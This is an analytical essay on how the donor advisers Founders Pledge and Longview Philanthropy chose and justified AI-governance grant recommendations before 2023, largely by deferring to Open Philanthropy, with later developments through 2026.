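# How Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy directed donors' money to AI governance before 2023

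## AI governance funding before 2023 and the role of donor advisers

AI governance means deciding how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the term also refers to the research field that studies those decisions. The field took shape between about 2016 and 2022. Most of the philanthropic money for its work on very advanced AI came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, two much smaller organisations, advised entrepreneurs and other wealthy people on where to give, and AI governance was among the causes they recommended.

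### What the field studied

Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford, defined AI governance more than once, and the differences matter for funding. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, defined governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. He also used the word in a normative sense for good processes, usually meaning effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. *Governing the AI Revolution*, his talk to machine-learning researchers, describes the narrower problem of designing global rules and bodies that give advanced AI the best chance of being built and used for good. A city's rules on face recognition belong to AI governance in the broad sense but hardly at all in the narrow one, which was Open Philanthropy's main concern.

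The research was mostly social science. In a version of the talk that Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation announced as *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe asked who the relevant actors are, what they want, how they might avoid an international arms race, and which forms of global governance are technically and politically possible. He had drafted a full agenda by July 2017. The published version, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), reported that experts expected superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within decades. GovAI's annual report for 2018 described the field as still in its infancy and named as funders Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

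### Why few foundations paid for it

Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* (2019) cited a count of about $583 million in donations to AI since 2015. Much of this went to universities, and some donors funded work on harms, such as the effect of AI on criminal justice and democratic norms. Hardly any donors funded work on AI systems that did not yet exist.

Open Philanthropy looked for other funders before it entered the field. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, set out its case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and knew of no other private funder of similar size. Elon Musk had supplied most of the money for a three-year grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, but had since turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Government funders worked under heavy constraints, and individual donors gave less or cared about other parts of the problem.

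The reasons are not mysterious, and Open Philanthropy called them understandable. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) the list runs: the issues are speculative, they lie beyond most actors' planning horizon, they may be intractable until later, and nobody may be able to forecast them even in broad strokes. Karnofsky had conceded much of this in 2016. The technology might be more than a century away, he wrote, and work on it "could easily be futile". He went ahead because he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, and because he thought philanthropy well suited to slow, patient support of new institutions. (He held the 10% figure with only "moderate robustness"; the figure he would defend firmly was 1%.)

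A grant in this field can also do harm. Karnofsky worried that people paid to discuss the misuse of AI would have a reason to seek attention, and so might bring on premature regulation. Open Philanthropy calls the general problem "sign uncertainty", meaning that the funder does not know whether reaching a goal would be good or bad. In its example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. The expected value is 40 units, so each expected unit costs $25,000. If the chance of benefit stays at 40% but there is also a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units and each costs $50,000, even though the grant is twice as likely to help as to harm. Open Philanthropy met this problem more often in AI governance than in its grants for technical research.

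### Open Philanthropy

Moskovitz and Tuna started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, and it formed a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded. According to the encyclopedia article *Open Philanthropy*, the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began to operate independently in 2017. It has been called Coefficient Giving since late 2025. Tuna told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, that people in philanthropy had often told her to follow her passions. She wanted someone to work out where a gift would do the most good, which is also the aim of effective altruism, a movement Open Philanthropy has always been close to. Open Philanthropy began, in form, as an adviser to one wealthy client, and Good Ventures still holds the money and pays it out on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

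Open Philanthropy's staff choose causes by importance, neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether money can make a difference). They accept that most grants may fail if a few succeed on a large scale, which they call hits-based giving. Within a cause, a programme officer finds and investigates possible grantees. Open Philanthropy's *What “Open” means to us* (2021) divides the grant process into investigation, conditional approval, formal approval, and evaluation and close. The decision is effectively made at the conditional stage, when the investigator writes up the case and senior leaders discuss it, often within a week or two.

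Open Philanthropy once gave its grant officers freedom within limits set by "Holden and Cari", the chief adviser and the funder. For at least 90% of an officer's grantmaking, the two had to be able to imagine supporting the grant if they knew more about it, even if they doubted it was a good idea. Up to 40% of the portfolio could rest on that test alone, so at least half had to meet a stricter one. Up to 10% needed only basic checks. The current version of the rule, in *Our Grantmaking So Far* on the site of Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, has "senior staff" in place of the two names.

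By 2019 Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to AI risk as a whole, half of it to found a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the 2020 account, its governance funding focused on "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution. The definition doesn't require superintelligence or any particular design, so even narrow systems would qualify if, in a worst case, they automated parts of nuclear command and caused an unintended war.

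Open Philanthropy was trying to buy four things:

- research on how AI may develop and which intermediate goals would help, for example at GovAI;
- research and advocacy for the few goals it already believed in, such as ways to gain high assurance that an advanced system will behave as intended;
- people and institutions for the field, through scholarships and career advice;
- training and advice for governments and companies.

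The funder had no concrete list of intermediate goals because its expectations kept changing. Its grants therefore went largely toward building understanding and training people, with policy to come later. Grantees did not need to share its interest in transformative AI, provided their work seemed likely to help. This complicates comparisons of grant lists, since two funders can back the same think tank for quite different reasons.

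The account lists all 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for AI governance, which date from 2015 to 2020, with 17 from 2020. For 22 of the grants, staff guessed that more than 90% of the money supported governance work. Spending varied from year to year, depending on how much staff time the area got and which opportunities arose.

### What a donor adviser does

A donor adviser is an organisation that researches giving opportunities and recommends them to donors, who make the final decision. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky describes a problem at large foundations, where a few decision-makers must find many opportunities that they understand well enough to feel good about. Donors need advisers because they have the same problem.

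An adviser's work starts with a conversation, often before the donor has settled on a cause. According to EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*, Longview's fullest service then includes a learning series with experts, residential summits and a giving strategy for the individual donor. The adviser then recommends particular grants and does due diligence, checking that each recipient is sound and can lawfully use the money. Once the donor has decided and the grant has been paid, the adviser assesses what it achieved and reports to the donor, who may by then be thinking about the next gift. Longview charges nothing for these services.

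Money can pass through an adviser in several forms, and they reveal very different amounts about the adviser's judgement.

A recommendation is advice to fund an organisation, which may or may not lead to a gift. For example, an adviser might send a founder who has just sold her company a short case for funding a think tank, and she might give it £100,000, £50,000 or nothing. Any gift reflects both her judgement and the adviser's.

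In a discretionary fund, many donors pay into one pool and the staff choose the grants, so donors decide only whether to trust the staff with their money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford set up for individual donors, worked this way. By November 2020 it had raised more than $4.8 million and paid out over $4.1 million of it, according to the University of Oxford's *Changing how and what people give to effective altruistic causes*. Longview later opened public funds of its own.

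A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. If the same founder pays £1 million into one in the year of her sale, the money belongs to the charity. Over the next ten years she proposes grants, and the charity legally makes them. The idea for each grant may be hers or someone else's.

If a donor asks her adviser's charity to send £50,000 from her account to her old university, and the adviser never suggested it, that is a donor-directed grant. The adviser only does the paperwork, but the grant can still appear in the adviser's total of money moved. A large total is therefore weak evidence of an adviser's influence until someone separates these grants from the rest.

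### Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy

Founders Pledge started in London in 2015. It asks technology entrepreneurs to promise at least 2% of their proceeds to charity when they exit, usually by selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange. According to Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for its expansion into Germany, France and Sweden, it also helps members make thoughtful decisions about where to give. The pledge doesn't commit founders to a particular cause, so AI governance had to compete with other causes for their donations, and the money arrived only if and when their companies did well.

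Longview Philanthropy began with a few very rich donors. Natalie Cargill, a former London barrister, founded it in 2018 as Effective Giving UK. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a book of essays, described it as a nonprofit that advised major donors and whose services were free, independent and open to outside review. The book's priorities are longtermist, meaning that they treat protecting future generations as a leading moral concern. One of its eleven chapters deals with AI safety. In March 2022 the EA Forum page still listed Longview's core areas as existential risk reduction, institutions for future generations and global priorities research, so AI governance came under a wider heading. Longview now refuses money from frontier AI companies and their founders, and does not let donors direct or approve its evaluations.

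Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was an early client whose case shows how closely such an adviser could work with Open Philanthropy. He learned about effective altruism through Effective Giving UK. His advisers helped him settle on the long-term future as his top priority, and in 2019 he pledged most of his wealth, over $500 million, to it. They also looked for grants for him, then initiated a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2019) announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Delo would at first provide about $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to allocate. The plan was never carried out. Open Philanthropy dropped it after prosecutors charged Delo, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid for the grants that Open Philanthropy had already promised partly in his name.

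### Two accounts of what the advisers added

One view is that the advisers broadened support for the field by finding donors whom Open Philanthropy would not have reached and having their own researchers assess the grantees independently. The other is that Open Philanthropy decided which organisations deserved money, and the advisers passed its judgement on to more donors. Each view can be partly right, because an adviser can bring in new donors without assessing grantees independently. Delo, for example, was a new donor, but Open Philanthropy's staff would have picked his grants.

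There is some reason to take the second account seriously. Both advisers worked close to effective altruism, and in 2016 Karnofsky listed among his reservations that this community might be an "echo chamber" for Open Philanthropy's views. When funders cannot be sure whether a goal is good or bad, a second opinion is very useful, provided it is independent.

Around the end of this period, Open Philanthropy's team for building the effective altruism community wrote that longtermism seemed to have a "funding overhang", meaning that there was more capital than good projects could use and that the projects struggled to hire. If that was also true of AI governance, another million dollars for an organisation Open Philanthropy already supported would have made little difference. Funding a promising group that Open Philanthropy's staff had missed, or had no time to investigate, would have been more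 useful.

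## How Founders Pledge chose its AI recommendations

Founders Pledge's main list of recommendations before 2023 included two AI organisations. Open Philanthropy had already funded both, and Founders Pledge told its members that it had relied on Open Philanthropy's staff when choosing them. The list came from a report on threats to human survival, which covered AI as one of four dangers.

### The argument of "Safeguarding the future"

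John Halstead, a researcher at Founders Pledge, published *Safeguarding the future* in January 2019, and Founders Pledge updated it in December 2020. Halstead (2019) wrote the report for members who value future generations, and argued that protecting civilisation should be a top priority for them.

Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary*, the online digest of the report, opens by arguing that natural threats are probably small, since humans have survived 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes, and that the serious threats are recent and man-made. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have become better able to feed a growing population and cut child mortality, but also more able to cause destruction. Nuclear weapons may have been the first technology that could end humanity, and Founders Pledge thought biotechnology and AI might prove worse. It put the risk of a global catastrophe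 this century at plausibly more than 1 in 100.

It then explains why so few people work on the problem. Future generations would gain the most, but they can't vote or pay anyone to protect them. No single country enjoys all the benefits of reducing a global risk. The dangers are unprecedented and fairly unlikely, so leaders give them little attention, and people react to a million deaths much as they react to a hundred million. Founders Pledge concluded that donors could find "low-hanging fruit" and compared them to venture capitalists, who can make outsized returns in large, uncrowded markets.

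The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because investors also leave a market empty when nobody can make money in it. Open Philanthropy itself suggested that AI governance was neglected partly because its problems might be intractable for now. Governments' neglect of a whole class of risks is also little evidence that a particular think tank is short of money.

Founders Pledge's reasoning about AI started from the idea that a slight advantage in intelligence over chimpanzees gave humans control of the planet. Most AI researchers who had answered surveys expected human-level systems within 100 years, and nobody knew how to align such systems with human interests. Narrow systems already sometimes did what their designers specified instead of what the designers wanted. Those failures were usually trivial, but similar ones might be serious in a highly capable system connected to much of the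 world's infrastructure. Such a system could also make one state unassailably powerful.

The danger of an unassailable state is clearly a governance problem, but Founders Pledge gave governance only one sentence. It named three ways to reduce the risk: building a field of safety-minded researchers, technical research and governance work. It gave some reason to think the first two could work. It wrote only that governance work was at an early stage and could focus on the coordination problems of transformative AI (Open Philanthropy's term for its focus) and on raising awareness nationally and internationally. Members who read this would not have learned which governance problems mattered most or who was good at working on them.

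The Founders Pledge staff member who announced the report on the EA Forum, in *New Founders Pledge report on existential risk*, doubted that it held "much novel content" apart from some of the climate change material. Its value might lie in framing the subject for people new to it, and members were showing quite a lot of interest. An introductory report is a sensible thing for an adviser to publish, but any original judgement about AI would then have to come from the choice of grantees.

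### Which organisations it listed, and when

According to Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity*, its researchers identify the most pressing problems, then prioritise solutions, and finally look for organisations that carry out those solutions well, so they don't have to review every charity in a field. A report takes between two and six months. Founders Pledge thanked current and former Open Philanthropy staff for their expertise and background research in the search for organisations for its AI report.

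The online summary names five grantees. Two work mainly on AI: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, work on biological threats. The fifth is Philip Tetlock's research at the University of Pennsylvania on forecasting global catastrophes.

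A page on the EA Forum gives the number of recommendations as four, probably because CSET joined the list later. CSET opened only in 2019, the year of the first edition. Founders Pledge's case for it discusses principles that the US Defense Department published in early 2020, so at least that text is later than the first edition. CHAI was on the list by June 2019, when it announced the recommendation on its own site (CHAI 2019). A note on the summary gives 2019 as the year of its last update, but the note must be wrong because a footnote in the summary cites a book from 2020. Judging from these dates, the list probably grew from four to five in the 2020 update.

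Founders Pledge's *Safeguarding the Future of Humanity* describes how Erik Bergman, a member who had co-founded the marketing company Catena Media, gave $100,000 and let the guests at a London technology conference decide where it went. They heard about four of the five options, all but Johns Hopkins, and voted. CHAI got the largest share, $43,280, and CSET got $17,910. The guests could choose only among organizations that Founders Pledge had put in front of them, so the evidence for those organizations matters.

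### The evidence for CHAI

CHAI is a borderline case of AI governance because its main work is technical, according to Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Its researchers want to build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, stay uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Advising governments and shaping public opinion come third, after research and training. Its leaders include Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook.

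Founders Pledge gave four reasons for recommending CHAI. The first was that Open Philanthropy, which Founders Pledge called "our research partner", recommended CHAI as one of the highest-impact organisations in the world working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The other three were CHAI's research, its work in building the field, and its engagement with policy and public opinion.

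Founders Pledge supported its claim that CHAI was helping the safety field grow by citing Daniel Dewey, "the expert we defer to in this area", who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. A footnote cites the suggestions for individual donors that Open Philanthropy's staff published in 2017, where Dewey made his case for CHAI in one short paragraph with two pieces of evidence. A leading machine-learning conference had accepted a CHAI paper, *Inverse Reward Design*, for an oral presentation, and mainstream researchers had received it better than any other AI safety paper he knew of. CHAI's researchers had also reported that many applicants to Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI mentioned safety as a possible focus. Dewey called this "some evidence" of a positive effect on the field, and Founders Pledge repeated his sentence almost word for word.

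Similarly, Founders Pledge told members that Russell was more focused on the extreme dangers of advanced AI than any other mainstream researcher of comparable seniority, and it cited Open Philanthropy's 2016 page about CHAI for this claim.

Founders Pledge did add newer material. It reported that CHAI had produced dozens of papers since 2016, took about seven interns a year, and was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students in 2020–21. Former students and staff had gone to Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. CHAI's 2019 workshop drew 85 people at an estimated cost of $1,000 each, and the online one in 2020 drew 150. Founders Pledge also argued that a centre at a leading university could lend academic legitimacy to a controversial subject, a point missing from Dewey's paragraph.

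These figures show that CHAI was busy and well connected, but not how far it had achieved its declared aim of changing the way other researchers build AI. Founders Pledge also gave no budget for CHAI and no estimate of its funding gap, so a founder with £100,000 to give would not learn what the money would fund.

### The evidence for CSET

CSET fits the governance label much better than CHAI. It writes research for US policymakers on security and new technology, and employs people early in their careers, hoping they will move into government. It had much less of a track record than CHAI, as the researcher Aidan Goth acknowledged in Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Founders Pledge again gave as its first reason that Open Philanthropy, the "research partner", recommended the organization, but this time it had also looked for evidence of results.

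CSET gave Founders Pledge two case studies of its influence on policy, but Founders Pledge could publish only one. That case study concerned the Defense Department's principles for its own use of AI. CSET researchers had attended the department's workshops while officials were drafting the principles. The published principles include one on responsible deployment and another on reliability, safety and security, both close to CSET's concerns.

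Attendance does not prove that CSET influenced the principles, since the department might have chosen the same ones anyway. Founders Pledge looked for in-depth analysis of the principles' value or of CSET's part in them and found none. But the supporting documentation listed two CSET staff as consultants, which Founders Pledge treated as some evidence that security officials respected the think tank. The evidence supports that modest conclusion. This search is the closest thing to an independent check in the two write-ups, although CSET had supplied the case.

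Founders Pledge recommended CSET mainly for its organisational strength, and above all for its founding director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, and had founded New Harvest, a research institute for cellular agriculture. Anyone could verify that career, and the argument would have been familiar to Founders Pledge's members because venture investors also often bet on proven founders.

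Founders Pledge admitted that new organisations are riskier to fund, but Matheny's past successes, CSET's partnership with Georgetown and Open Philanthropy's recommendation partly reassured it. Open Philanthropy's recommendation was therefore both a reason to give and a reason to worry less about the risk. Founders Pledge also did not know how much of CSET's funding gap other donors would fill over the next year, and warned that this could affect the impact of its members' gifts. Its case for CHAI contains no similar warning.

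### Open Philanthropy's suggestions for individual donors

The staff suggestions were never meant to be relied on this heavily. When Karnofsky published the first set in December 2015, he explained that Open Philanthropy looked for grants with large institutional donors in mind. He had polled his colleagues because some individuals had asked for ideas. That list included no AI organisations.

The caveats hardly changed from year to year. The organisations were "reasonably strong options", which Karnofsky distinguished from outright recommendations. The explanations were short and informal, and he didn't expect them to persuade anyone who didn't already trust the person making the suggestion. In the 2019 edition, Open Philanthropy added that the suggestions came from individual officers or teams and need not match its "all things considered" view.

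Another caveat was that when Open Philanthropy's staff found a funding gap they wanted to fill, they often recommended filling all of it with a single grant. If a think tank could make good use of another $2 million and Open Philanthropy granted the whole sum, a founder who read its praise and sent $50,000 would be too late to help fill the gap. The staff therefore listed only organisations whose gaps they had, for whatever reason, left partly open.

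Open Philanthropy sometimes left room for other funders on purpose. In 2017 it was paying about 75% of the budget of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, another of Founders Pledge's five recommendations. Jaime Yassif, Open Philanthropy's biosecurity officer, wrote that the center would be stronger with more funders and could use another $500,000 a year. A donor adviser needs to know this, but Dewey's entry on CHAI gives no such figure and doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy hadn't given more.

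A place on the list thus implied room for more money only at the time of writing. Founders Pledge's text on CHAI describes events of 2020 but still cites the 2017 edition, although Open Philanthropy had published two more by the end of 2019. The 2017 edition had no entry for CSET, which did not yet exist. Open Philanthropy's staff may have given Founders Pledge newer and stronger advice in private, though members had no way to tell. The phrase "one of the highest-impact organizations" does go well beyond anything Dewey wrote in public.

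Founders Pledge also did not simply copy Dewey's list of five AI options. Dewey put his own long-term donations into one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund. Another was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he thought had the best chance of producing researchers in AI strategy and governance. That made it more relevant than CHAI to a donor interested in governance. Founders Pledge left the institute out of its five recommendations, even though three of the institute's researchers had commented on the report, and gave no reason in the summary. The reason may be that Dewey admitted he had no detailed model of what extra money would do there.

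### Was it reasonable to defer?

Founders Pledge's small research team had good reasons to defer to Dewey. In its *2020 research review*, Founders Pledge counted 19 new recommendations, four new reports and three major updates in a year, on causes that ranged from the pandemic to animal welfare. Its researchers could not match Dewey, who spent most of his time on AI risk. Open Philanthropy also monitored its grants, so it could see how grantees performed. Dewey himself deferred to Nick Beckstead, a colleague who managed the Long-Term Future Fund. He gave to the fund because he trusted Beckstead's judgement and thought money went further when somebody with time and experience gave it out in large amounts.

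Founders Pledge named Dewey, thanked Open Philanthropy and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made "several unrelated grants" to it. According to the EA Forum, these came to more than $8.7 million by May 2022. Nothing suggests that the grants bought a recommendation, but they did give Founders Pledge another reason to trust Open Philanthropy and less reason to look for its mistakes.

Disclosure can't answer two objections. First, a founder who hears that both Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy recommend CHAI will naturally count two opinions, when there is mostly just one. Second, Founders Pledge did consult outsiders about its report, but of the 11 people it thanked for comments, one worked at Open Philanthropy and several others at institutes that study existential risk. People in those jobs were better placed to improve the report's argument than to question its premises.

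The other objection comes from Dewey himself. He warned in his 2017 entry that how Open Philanthropy should use its resources is "a very different question" from how an individual donor should give, and he urged donors to investigate for themselves and to read many different people. Founders Pledge was in a position to do that for its members. I doubt that more research by generalists would have improved on Open Philanthropy's view of whether CHAI and CSET were any good. But deference was much less useful for judging whether they still needed money from founders, and Founders Pledge did the least work on that question.

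### From recommendations to its own grants

The method began to change in 2021, when Founders Pledge recommended a new programme that trains students and scholars to work on AI and other extreme risks. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* repeats the sentence about its "research partner", but this time Founders Pledge also reported how the programme would use more money. It would spend about $100,000 a year on a postdoctoral fellow and about the same on part of the salary of its co-director, Paul Edwards, who had no tenured post.

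A larger change came with the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which the EA Forum dates to 2022. Founders Pledge's staff choose the grants for this discretionary fund. At the launch, Founders Pledge planned to build on its research into great power conflict, and gave as an example an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons and vehicles. It saw the fund as a complement to existing grantmakers and expected to co-fund some projects with them. The fund started too late to have much effect on AI governance before 2023.

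Two years later, *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024) examined AI in full, which Halstead's report had not done. Tom Barnes had spent part of that year on secondment to the British government as an AI policy expert, and became convinced that governments were unprepared. He wanted donors to strengthen global resilience, government capacity, coordination between the major players and technical safety research. Three of those four aims concern governance, which had received one sentence in the earlier summary.

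Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* matched an organisation to each aim: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank; the Institute for Law and AI; the Effective Institutions Project; and FAR AI, a technical research group. Founders Pledge described them as organisations "we have recently evaluated" and credited no research partner in the announcement.

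Barnes also exposed his reasoning to criticism. He had argued that AI companies would underinvest in safety because society bears the costs. A commenter on Founders Pledge's announcement replied that most technologies impose costs on others, and that the deeper problem with AI is that nobody can predict its effects. A funder persuaded by Barnes might favor taxes or regulation, while one persuaded by the commenter might find research more useful.

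The staff chose the fund's later grants themselves. In 2024 Founders Pledge supported work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on the dangers of AI competition between the United States and China. Its *2025 Impact Report* lists ten grants totaling $1.68 million, and seven of them, totaling about $990,000, dealt mainly or partly with AI. The largest, $250,000, paid for the Center for a New American Security to bring together experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, countries whose factories and equipment advanced AI depends on. Smaller grants funded unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, a course on AI for arms-control negotiators, and journalism.

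In the first half of 2026, the fund shifted its focus to regulators. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports five grants worth about $1.16 million, including $200,000 that members gave alongside the fund. FAR AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to test whether AI models manipulate people, work that the EU's AI Office needed before its enforcement powers began in August. Another $63,000 went to a group that makes test results comparable across laboratories. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, received $301,600 to coordinate some 130 organisations, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Two of the five recipients had been on the 2024 list, so Founders Pledge was by then following up its own evaluations.

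Founders Pledge has also changed how it describes itself. In its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, it promises to fill gaps where the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular actors, and it calls its independence "a strategic asset". Founders Pledge wrote this to attract donors, and as a small fund it had reason to emphasize what larger ones lack. However, its staff did originate a forum on great powers and extreme risks at the US National Academy of Sciences, which has since attracted other funders. In biosecurity, it still works closely with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and says it aims to bring in new donors so that the field depends less on any one of them.

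## How Longview Philanthropy chose its AI recommendations

Founders Pledge mostly listed organisations that its members could support, while Longview investigated particular grants, each with its own purpose and budget. This difference ought to matter, because deciding the size of a grant requires finding out what the money would buy and who else might pay for it. Founders Pledge's case for CHAI was weakest on those points. But Longview has published little of what it recommended before 2023. Only one grant it recommended in those years to an organisation working mainly on AI seems to be public, and it went to CHAI.

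### From a longlist to a grant

Longview chooses a field, then a narrower area within it, and then looks for projects. A field qualifies if solving its problem would make a huge difference, if Longview can make progress quickly, and if few others work on it. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* gives vaccines as an example. Before COVID-19, the staff were looking for projects that might speed up vaccine production, which they thought was an unusually practical way to stop a pandemic.

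Projects reach the longlist from two sources, Longview's own researchers and its network of outside experts. A group that neither has heard of stands little chance. (Longview did not take applications for the public fund it opened in 2022 either.)

The staff begin with nine questions about each of the most promising projects. These include whether the key people are competent, what similar work has achieved, how much good the grant would do for its cost, and how it could fail or do harm. The staff also work out what would happen if Longview recommended nothing, since a project that another funder would pay for anyway gains little from a new donor. In the second stage, they resolve any remaining questions, set the budget, and write down concrete predictions about the grant's effects.

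If at least two members of the team then regard the opportunity as exceptional, Longview recommends it to the donors it advises. The rule allows grants that most colleagues doubt, which suits hits-based giving, an approach Longview shares with Open Philanthropy. The rule is stricter for a small team, since two votes out of three would be harder to get than two out of fifteen. Outsiders have seen almost nothing of the proposals that failed to get two votes.

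Longview gives the donor a written report with the main premises, the evidence and a plan for monitoring the grant. Longview also sets out the best case against the grant, explains why it recommends the grant anyway, and makes numerical predictions. For a $300,000 grant to a think tank to hire two researchers, for example, it might predict an 80% chance that both will be at work within nine months. The donor can check that more easily than a promise that the grant will strengthen the field. The case against a grant matters particularly in AI governance, where Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether reaching a goal would be good or bad.

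If the donor agrees, Longview carries out due diligence, which includes asking the recipient about any large changes ahead. The money may come from the donor's foundation, a donor-advised fund or one of Longview's own funds. After the grant is made, staff check in regularly, compare results with what they expected and consider whether they would make the same grant again. They do a new investigation before renewing a grant.

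### What can be shown for the years before 2023

Longview's description of this procedure is recent. It appears in *Our Grantmaking Principles* (2025) and, almost word for word, in a 2026 text, but neither describes how the staff worked in 2019.

Better evidence comes from a 2023 review of Longview's work by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. Its researcher Michael Townsend looked at several grants, including one that Longview had made "several years ago". Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, did not name the recipient but wrote that Longview had disclosed possible conflicts of interest, reviewed the organisation's own evaluation of its impact, and set out the case against the grant, which was that the work might do harm or the organisation might not repeat its past success. Longview had also forecast how the organisation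 would perform on key measures. It wrote two follow-up documents but never fully checked those forecasts, so Townsend compared them with public information and found that the organisation had done as well as Longview predicted or better. His one complaint was that the notes on the people running the project contained nothing negative.

Several funders wanted this project to go ahead. In such cases, each funder may wait for the others to pay so that it can spend its own money elsewhere, and the project may get nothing. Longview had calculated its share in a way meant to avoid this problem, but it blacked out the calculation in the documents that Townsend saw.

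So Longview was already using much of its later procedure for at least one grant, including the case against the grant, the forecasts and the attention to other funders. Nothing indicates that the grant was related to AI.

Longview may not have been able to investigate AI projects as closely. The specialist programme it launched in December 2021 dealt with nuclear security. In July 2022, according to the EA Forum, it was recruiting someone to help lead that programme and one more grantmaker for other existential risks. Its published argument for AI grants was short. Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published no earlier than 2022, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. On average, they put the chance of an extremely bad result at 14%. Longview concluded that people must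 learn to build systems that reliably pursue their users' goals. It covered AI governance in one sentence, saying that companies and governments must also coordinate well enough to spread those methods and keep a malicious or reckless actor from deciding the world's future.

### The Longtermism Fund

On 11 August 2022 Longview and Giving What We Can launched the Longtermism Fund, a discretionary fund open to anyone. Giving What We Can had proposed it and wrote its public reports, and Longview chose the grants. The organisers timed the launch around the coming publication of *What We Owe The Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism. They expected the book to bring in people who would want to do something, and for many of them giving money would be simplest. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) hoped that the fund might one day grow as GiveWell had,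 which handled hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The existing Long-Term Future Fund mostly backed individuals and very young organisations, and newcomers could find its grants hard to understand. Longview therefore added two tests to its usual criteria. It asked whether a wide range of donors could follow the case for a project, and whether the project would benefit from having many donors instead of one large one. A group that wants to change public opinion, for instance, may be more convincing if hundreds of people pay for it. Originally, a project had to pass only one of the two tests. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, titled with the name the fund took in late 2023, describes them as preferences instead of requirements.

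Both tests favour organisations that other funders already know. Open Philanthropy can also easily find a group with a clear public case and an established record, and a broad donor base is most useful to a group that would otherwise depend on one donor. The second test might widen a grantee's donor base without adding a new grantee to the field.

Nuño Sempere, commenting on the launch, suspected that the best opportunities were too hard to explain to pass the first test. Another commenter, Linch, replied that this would do little harm, since skilled grantmakers could recognise such projects and forward them to other funders. Townsend at first partly agreed with Sempere, thinking that the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might well do more good per dollar, but he dropped that view after studying both funds in 2023.

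Sempere also noted that none of the fund's managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity, and that AI grants can be especially hard to judge. Townsend replied on the EA Forum that grants outside the managers' own areas would be "heavily informed by others with expertise in those areas", including Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund, the charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had also given Longview $15 million. Townsend was speaking for Giving What We Can, so Longview might have put it differently. But the fund's own page still states that Longview sometimes bases its view on "its independent judgement of evaluations done by other funders".

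That phrase could mean anything from a Longview researcher testing another funder's premises one by one to reading the conclusion and finding it plausible. Either way, the other funder has gathered the facts and probably found the project, so the donor gets less than a full second opinion.

The first grants came in December 2022. Together they used up the $175,000 that 295 donors had given, roughly $590 each. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) lists them:

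| Recipient | Grant | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $70,000 | Graduate students, affiliated researchers and infrastructure |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity group | $60,000 | Scientists, a trial of air sanitisation, and a policy unit |
| Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team | $30,000 | Researchers and research support |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $15,000 | Nuclear policy work, advocacy and fellowships |

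Longview chose CHAI for its record of training researchers in AI alignment and building up the academic field, largely the same reasons Founders Pledge had given. Longview did not mention CHAI's work with policymakers.

The size of the grant is little evidence of how much CHAI needed. The organisers had decided to support several causes in this round and to divide the money roughly as they expected to divide it in future, so the sum depended on how much donors had given and how much weight AI should have. The public also did not see the best case against the grant. Townsend later found that Longview had considered downsides in almost every case where he could see its reasoning, and he blamed Giving What We Can, his own employer, for leaving them out of the public reports.

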